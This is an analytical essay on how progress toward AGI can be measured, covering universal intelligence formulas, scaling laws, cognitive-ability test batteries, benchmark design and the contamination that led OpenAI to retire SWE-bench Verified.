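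Measuring AI progress is likely to be harder than measuring temperature was for Regnault, for two reasons. Mercury, alcohol and air all expand when heated, so thermometers made with them differed only in how large a temperature rise they showed. AI systems often improve at one thing and not another, so different tests can rank them differently. Developers also know what the tests look like and can train systems for them, a problem that thermometers don't have.

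### A formula for general intelligence

One well-known attempt at a theory of what AGI research is trying to build is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence". The paper defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is just a number. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format. The score is

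*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

- *π* is the agent, and *Υ(π)* is its universal intelligence.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

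The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They note that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

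For example, three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in only the most complex one scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in only the other two scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the basic program has some success in a great many environments.

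This gives AI research a common scale for comparing different kinds of progress, which it otherwise lacks. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected reward. But nobody can build AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

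Nobody can compute the score either. Finding *K* for an environment would require running every program shorter than the best one found so far to see whether any of them produces the same description. Some of those programs will still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. So a researcher can set an upper limit on an environment's complexity by finding a short program for it, but in general can't rule out a shorter one.

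People could live with an approximation. The choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure length, is a worse problem. Legg and Hutter argue that it matters little because a program of fixed length can translate between any two machines. Switching machines therefore adds at most that program's length to any complexity, and for reasonable machines the length is small. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so even a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million. The total also depends mostly on the simplest environments, for which a few bits make the most difference.

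Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an unfavourable machine, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a machine that favours it. For example, in a suitably designed programming language, the shortest program could describe a world that gives full reward for always pressing the left button, while every other world takes a very long program. An agent that only pressed left would then score close to the maximum. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse the ranking of agents, so the measure isn't even ordinal across machines.

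A committee could settle on one machine, as committees have settled on the metre, but it would then be deciding which agents count as intelligent, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doesn't accept the formula's appeal to Occam's razor. The formula also gives chess a tiny weight because describing chess takes many bits. Describing the work of running a mine or a law firm takes far more, so most of what people want from AGI would barely affect the score. Nor has anyone worked out the score of a human being, so the formula doesn't provide a target comparable to the distance to the Moon.

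### Scaling laws

For the vehicle, AI research does have something like the rocket equation. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of one half, that piece adds 1 bit. A probability of one quarter adds 2 bits. The loss is the average over a large amount of text, so lower is better. Researchers have found that it falls in a regular way as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form of the scaling law, which in simpler letters is

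*loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents by training many small models and fitting a curve to their losses.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If both exponents are 0.3, a round number for illustration, then ten times the computing power, used optimally, cuts the removable part of the loss by about 29%. Halving it takes about a hundred times the computing power, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. As with rockets, each further step multiplies the resources needed, and a developer can estimate the result before paying for the machine.

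The rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, whereas the scaling law is a curve fitted to experimental results. The two most influential studies of the scaling law disagreed about its practical consequences. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training data, which led developers to train some early language models on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models.

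Lourie and colleagues tested how much the tuning matters by training small models with various combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations per size. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. This suggests that the regularity is real, since it gets clearer with more careful tuning. But they also warn that small errors compound when anyone extrapolates the loss to much larger models.

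### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

The Bumper rocket's altitude followed from good physics, but it was the wrong measure of progress in spaceflight. Whether loss is a good measure of progress toward AGI depends on whether it is more like altitude or more like delta-v.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, went up and down, or got worse.

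They also found that loss depends on the text used to measure it. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. When they measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. Which training text looked better therefore depended on the text used to measure loss. This looks very much like the failure Regnault was testing for, in which two thermometers of the same type give different readings.

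Some of the irregularity may come from the experiments rather than the models. Two research groups tested models on the same set of common-sense questions but used different numbers of answer choices. Performance went up and down in one group's results and improved smoothly in the other's. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one set of models, apparently because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

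In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion by predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without using loss. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks. Their formula is *−log(accuracy) = A/C^α*, where *C* is the computing power and *A* and *α* are different for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first subtract the score expected from guessing. If accuracy is 50% and *α* is 0.2, ten times the computing power would raise accuracy to about 65%, and a hundred times would raise it to about 76%.

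They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of larger runs, with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The largest miss, on school mathematics problems, was under 6 points. Using loss as an intermediate step gave worse predictions, because the errors of two fitted curves add up.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, left out results within 5 points of guessing when they fitted the curves, and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. Leaving out scores near guessing removes the region where sudden jumps begin. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at more tasks and at several collections of training text. The two results are compatible if performance is predictable for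 popular benchmarks within one way of building models, and much less predictable outside those conditions.

Other work supports this reading. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same text, even if their size and design differ. This does not hold when the training text differs, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that the choice of text can change performance at equal computing power. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studied models trained on chemical data. Their loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on later tasks.

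So loss is somewhat like delta-v within a single training recipe, but more like altitude across recipes. Even within a recipe, nobody knows what loss AGI would require. Measuring how well people predict text wouldn't give us that number, because a person can be an excellent engineer or nurse and still be bad at guessing the next word of a web page.

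## Can a test of human cognitive abilities say how far AI has to go?

Nobody knows how low an AGI's loss would need to be, but on tests written for people, human scores provide a target. If a typical adult can repeat seven digits from memory and a machine can repeat three, the machine is four short. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people and adding up the shortfalls.

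### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and draws its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method. Psychologists give many people a variety of tests and look for those whose scores rise and fall together. For instance, people who are good at learning word pairs tend to be good at retelling a story, so the theory puts both narrow abilities under a broad one, long-term memory. It has dozens of narrow abilities, fewer broad ones, and the g factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

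Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and counted a system that scores 100% as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
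| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
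| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points come from narrower tests. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, such as discovering an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 lost half the points for induction and the point for adaptation. To test long-term storage, a grader might ask a system to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. Neither model got any points for long-term storage.

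Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples, and let graders use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed exam. Developers therefore have no single set of questions to train on, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so it is out of date as a figure for AI in general.

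### What "57% of the way" can mean

A score of 57% means AI is 57% of the way to AGI only if the test has a defined endpoint and each point is an equal step toward it. Hendrycks and colleagues define the endpoint of their battery, 100%, as a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. But they don't say what an ordinary graduate would score, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

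The steps are clearly unequal. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, for example by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, earns 1 point, the same as planning and half as much as calculus. Few people would say that a system that learned to draw circles had come as far as one that learned to plan, but either could gain a point.

The total also depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are worth 20 points each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 scores 74%. If those three are worth only 5 points each and the other seven split the remaining 85, it scores 48.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

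GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, however, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The battery is therefore much better for ranking these two models than for showing how far apart they are.

A forecaster who extends the past rise in the total score is assuming that abilities which didn't improve at all will start improving as fast as the others did. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate a system would reach 100% in early 2029. A third of those 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 got zero because it could process neither images nor sound. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored exactly the same as GPT-4.

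### When one ability is missing

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would average 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with long-term memory storage as the missing ability, and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia despite its high total. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

One alternative to the average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so the same system scores 0%. That seems harsh for a machine that matches a well-educated adult at everything except forming new memories. The geometric mean also changes sharply when a score is near zero. If the tenth ability improves from 0% to 1%, the average rises from 90% to 90.1%, while the geometric mean rises from 0% to 63%.

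*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* looks for something between the two. It raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and then undoes the power:

*mean(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)*

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean. The paper's measure is the average of the results for every *p* from −1 to 1.

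| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The paper starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total. By the same method, the imaginary system with nine perfect abilities would score a little under 40%.

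The 16% in the middle of the GPT-5 row is a geometric mean, which should be zero because GPT-5 has a zero. It isn't, because the paper replaces every zero with a floor of 0.0001% to keep the formulas from breaking down. With a floor of 0.01%, the 16% would be 25%. The final score of 24% depends much less on the floor and would be about 22% without one, but it depends heavily on the range of *p*. A system with a zero gets almost nothing from negative values of *p*, so a range from 0 to 1 would nearly double GPT-5's score.

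The paper supports its measure with a comparison to ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%. GPT-5's 24% on the paper's measure is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because scores on a puzzle benchmark depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and with easier puzzles the scores would not have been close to 24%.

The paper is more persuasive on why a plain average misleads. It considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would go from 16% to about 55%. Nobody can say which better describes the progress without a rule for how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, and the coherence measure just averages over many possible rules.

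Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks unevenness is a large part of what remains. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he told a summit in February 2026 that current systems are very good at some things and very poor at others, and that AGI was still five to eight years away. He wants systems that keep learning from experience, the ability for which GPT-5 got no points, whereas today's are "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

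### Could partial progress be impossible to measure?

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that a better formula would not help, because the difficulty of evaluating partial progress may lie in general intelligence itself.

They ask the reader to suppose that AGI needs ten components that depend on one another. A system with all ten reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. They call this cognitive synergy. On its own, it would only make progress look slow until near the end.

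They then add a stronger assumption, that for any particular task someone can build a program that is much simpler than the six components and does the task better. This is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions hold, some narrow program will beat an unfinished AGI on every intermediate test, and following the scores will lead researchers away from AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain.

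Goertzel and Wigmore's evidence was mostly that researchers had trouble agreeing on tests. One proposed test was for a robot to enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. Others were to answer questions about a story or learn any video game from experience. Some researchers thought that each of these tests captured the central problem, while others expected that someone would pass it with a trick. The argument is convenient for people whose own AGI project has little to show. Goertzel and Wigmore evidently realised this, because they insist that they would love to have a good test. They also say plainly that they have proved nothing.

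In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed a test made of many different tasks, since a trick that works on one won't work on all of them. Goertzel replied that different systems would score highest depending on how the tasks were weighted. He was right about the weights, but such a test can still rank systems clearly when one is at least as good as another on every task, as GPT-5 was compared with GPT-4.

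Language models are evidence against the stronger assumption, because systems with large gaps in their abilities turned out to be useful and improved by degrees. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and still found a huge number of users. GPT-5 scores zero on one and less than half marks on four others, yet it does well at mathematics, reading and most kinds of reasoning. Narrow programs still beat it at some tasks, such as chess, but certainly not at every task.

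A defender of the original argument could reply that an ability on a psychologist's list isn't a component in Goertzel and Wigmore's sense, and that a language model isn't an unfinished AGI. It might be a narrow program that has an unusually wide range of abilities but will never become general, like Brooks's aircraft that can't reach the Moon. Nobody can refute this before someone builds an AGI. But the original argument was that tests couldn't detect real progress toward AGI, and this reply claims instead that the progress isn't toward AGI.

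The weaker idea of synergy, that the last missing ability could be worth far more than its 10 points, is more plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers compensate for the lack of long-term memory by putting everything relevant, such as an entire codebase, into the model's input. They argue that this fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a system that gained real memory might suddenly manage many jobs it couldn't do before, and no one could have predicted this from a total score that had been rising by a point a month.

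### A percentile for each faculty

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper Levels of AGI graded systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version, but nobody could apply the general version without a list of what to test.

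In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

These ten abilities differ from the ten listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, although both lists draw on research into human cognition. The earlier list has no separate entries for metacognition or attention. It does include speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately but leave out of their ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing speed from the earlier list would raise GPT-5's total score from 57% to 60%, so even this small disagreement about what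 counts as intelligence changes the measured distance to AGI.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Researchers test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that they can't end up in training data, and an independent party audits both tasks and results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
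3. For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

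Being above the median at everything is much rarer than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even if the correlation between every pair of faculties were 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet this standard. A machine that met it would be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

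Percentiles have a clear advantage over points because the median of a large, well-described sample could give the scale a fixed reference, as melting ice does for a thermometer. But the steps between percentiles are unequal. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about as much improvement as going from the 98th to the 99th. And once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise any further.

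Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough, partly because many are public, and they find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They haven't settled how to combine several tasks into one score for a faculty, which could be done with a simple average or a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Some human abilities may not matter for machines, and machines may have abilities that the list omits. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. The three system profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

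### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to get some of the missing tests written. It was held on Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning competitions, and offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month, and the organisers promised results on 1 June.

Turn Bench, a winning entry for executive functions, is a good example of such a test. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes two sets of simple games. In the first, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the plan. In the second, the player has three creatures that fight three opponents, and must learn by trial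 and error which creature does well against which opponent.

In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but kept building. In another, the model Qwen3-30B found a winning match on its third turn but kept retesting its other creatures until about turn 13, by which time the strengths had reversed.

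Five people tried the battle games and found them easy. That is enough to show that the models were failing at something undemanding, but the framework requires a far larger, representative sample. Even that might not help much, because if nearly everyone wins, human scores hardly differ, and a percentile can't distinguish a model slightly below normal from one far below it.

zxsimon has doubts about the test as well. A model may play badly because of how the instructions are worded, so a score reflects both what the model can do and how well the tester draws it out. And there is no reason to assume in advance that a model that does well at farm games will do well at real work. He thinks a good test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and he admits that Turn Bench does neither.

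### Do the tests mean the same thing for machines?

A short test can predict a good deal about a person because people who do well on it usually have other abilities too, as with the bar exam. In the discussion of his 2011 essay, Goertzel gave verbal analogies as another example. People who are good at them tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved them reasonably well at that time could do nothing else of value.

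GPT-5's scores show how much of this predictive power can disappear. A person who got full marks in calculus but couldn't remember anything from yesterday would be a remarkable neurological case. GPT-5 combines a perfect mathematics score with absent memory, and nobody could have inferred one from the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is to test every narrow ability directly instead of inferring it, so that abilities don't need to go together across the ten areas. But each test still only samples an ability, as when a few induction puzzles stand for induction in general, and that inference was also checked on people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this problem by treating any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and by advising graders to rephrase questions in case a model has seen them before.

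Some tests measure something different when they are given to an AI. Repeating a short list of words is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once, and scores on the task separate people well. A language model has the whole list in its input and can refer back to it at any point. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for this kind of text memory, although GPT-5 handles long documents much better. In the battery, that improvement appears under reading.

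Memory raises a harder question about what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses, and would test it together with its built-in tools. An assistant that writes notes to a file every evening and reads them every morning could score zero for long-term storage under the first approach and reach a high percentile for memory under the second. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test measures searching if the system may search the internet, so they say that people in the sample should at least get the same tools.

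Psychologists can also usually assume that an adult who answers a very easy question correctly today will do so again tomorrow, but AI developers can't assume this about their models. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam*) that checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that is right on 90% of its attempts at a question will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Testing such a model once, which is often enough for a person, would usually make it look reliable.

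Psychologists based the list of abilities on which test scores vary together across people, and a factor analysis of AI systems could produce different groupings. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems are strongly correlated with the computing power used to train them. This could be a sign of something like the g factor, or just mean that developers who spend more on training improve many capabilities at once.

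Comparing several tests of the same ability, as Regnault compared thermometers, would expose some of these problems. Researchers would also need to check whether a system's profile predicts how well it does a job unlike any of the tests. Psychologists had decades for this work and a very large number of people to test. AI researchers have far fewer systems to compare, many of them trained on much the same text, and developers may replace a system before anyone has finished studying it.

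## What does a benchmark score show about general capability?

Few AI systems get a full cognitive profile, but nearly every new one comes with benchmark scores, and most claims about the speed of AI progress are based on those scores. If a model scores 70% on a mathematics test where its predecessor scored 50%, it may be better at mathematics. The higher score could also come from learning one technique that works on many of the problems, from answers that appeared in its training data, or from testers correcting a faulty answer key between the two runs.

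### The same models on three tests

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmarks can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, though people often read this off plots of scores over time. A typical benchmark reports a percentage score on a mix of tasks, and its designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Lizka has no real background in benchmarking, by their own account, but anyone can check the point with simple arithmetic.

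Suppose a company releases three models, a year apart. All three can solve simple problems. Only the second and third can solve moderate ones, only the third can solve hard ones, and none can solve very hard ones. Three designers each write a test of 100 problems.

| | Simple | Moderate | Hard | Very hard | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 60% | Steady |
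| Test B | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 70% | 80% | Slowing |
| Test C | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20% | 30% | 80% | Accelerating |

The models are the same in every row. A journalist who saw only test B might write that progress was running out, and one who saw only test C might report a breakthrough. The designer of test B could also cut the third model's score from 80% to 16% by adding 400 problems too hard for it, so the 80% doesn't measure how much of mathematics the model has mastered.

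This can happen without anyone distorting a test on purpose. Lizka suspects that when existing benchmarks can't separate similar models, people feel pressure to find ones that can. Those benchmarks will have many tasks close to the current models' level, so the next model to pass that level will gain a lot of points at once.

Lizka's real example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. FrontierMath originally had 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points meant 60 more solved. A model that improved this much might be better at mathematics in general, or it might have learned a single skill that 60 similar problems required. The only way to find out is to look at which problems it solved, and the percentage is not much use after that.

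The three models rank in the same order on all three tests only because each model solves everything its predecessor solves. Real systems don't always follow this pattern. Epoch AI later added 50 harder problems to FrontierMath, called Tier 4. Lizka asks how to interpret the results if one system solves about 40% of the original problems and 20% of Tier 4, and another solves 60% and 5%. Over all 350 problems, the second system leads by 52% to 37%. If there had been 50 original problems and 300 in Tier 4, the first would lead by 23% to 13%.

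A model can also lead in one subject and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks and behind it on software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra*, a web page by the Italian company noze, points out that in OpenAI's own tables the model scores nearly perfectly on Tier 4 but comes last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects.

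A percentage score can usually rank two systems when one does nearly everything the other does and more, but it can't show how far either is from AGI. It can show speed only as a time lag between companies, a comparison Lizka accepts. Lizka is also less concerned about scores in a natural unit, such as the length of a task in human working time.

### What a science score is evidence of

A test with equal steps could still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well designers of language-model benchmarks justify the claim that their tests measure the abilities they name. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks and found 2,189. A small language model discarded most of the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the remaining 522, kept 445, and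 answered the same questions about each: what ability the designers had in mind, how they chose the tasks, how they scored the answers, and what evidence they gave for the test's validity.

| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78% |
| Gave some evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32% |
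| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when benchmark designers gave a definition, it was contested in 48% of cases. About 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available collections of questions, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing such questions with AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on it and still fail when the numbers get large.

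The exact percentages are slightly uncertain because two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bean and colleagues also covered only papers from academic conferences, leaving out tests that AI companies release without peer review. But they found weaknesses in nearly every paper, and slightly stricter or more lenient reviewers wouldn't have changed that.

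GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, was made much more carefully than most benchmarks. Experts wrote the questions and tested them on one another to make sure that specialists in other fields would struggle even with web access. People often describe a high score as PhD-level science.

But a GPQA question has a known answer and contains everything needed to work it out. A working chemist has to decide which question deserves a year of work, get the reaction to run, and notice that a strange reading comes from a dirty flask. As with the bar exam, a person who scores well can usually do these things too, but a language model may not be able to.

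Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, disagree about how much this matters. In a podcast from the organization, Burnham argues that a high GPQA score supports a modest claim very well, namely that the model can answer other self-contained science questions of the same difficulty, unless somebody cheated. He says the benchmark was never going to show how much that ability helps a scientist.

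If someone had told Adamczewski in 2020 that AI would get half of the GPQA questions right, he would have predicted a much larger effect on the economy than the one that followed. He thinks benchmark designers keep making this mistake, perhaps because long, messy real work is inherently hard to turn into a test.

An older benchmark, the Winograd schema, requires the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Burnham recalls a list of five signs that AGI had arrived, including a sufficient score on such sentences. AI systems now get nearly all of them right. Burnham thinks this was a real sign of something important, since people can now talk to computers, while Adamczewski doubts that AI at that level would have had much impact. Either way, the people who put the benchmark on the list expected too much of it. The mistakes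 in these examples all go in that direction, so Adamczewski's worry seems justified to me.

Burnham suggests testing for more general ability by keeping one hidden benchmark of boring office work and another of video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise at the same time. He adds that this could still mislead, because an AI company might happen to have bought training material that resembles one of the benchmarks.

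GPQA scores can rank systems by how well they answer hard science questions and show when they improved. Using the scores to rank systems as scientists is a guess. The scores cannot show how far a system still has to go, because a scientist who answered every question correctly would only be ready to start work.

### Models that remember the answers

Contamination means that a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public sources, as they do in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023.

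Each SWE-bench task is based on a bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the programmer's change, and writes its own change. That change must pass a set of tests the model hasn't seen, some of which check that it resolves the issue and others that it doesn't break anything else. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove bad tasks. Three engineers examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

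In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task, trying different approaches to find out what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the human programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line number from the task's identification number alone.

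A model can benefit from having seen relevant material in training without reciting it. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't properly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

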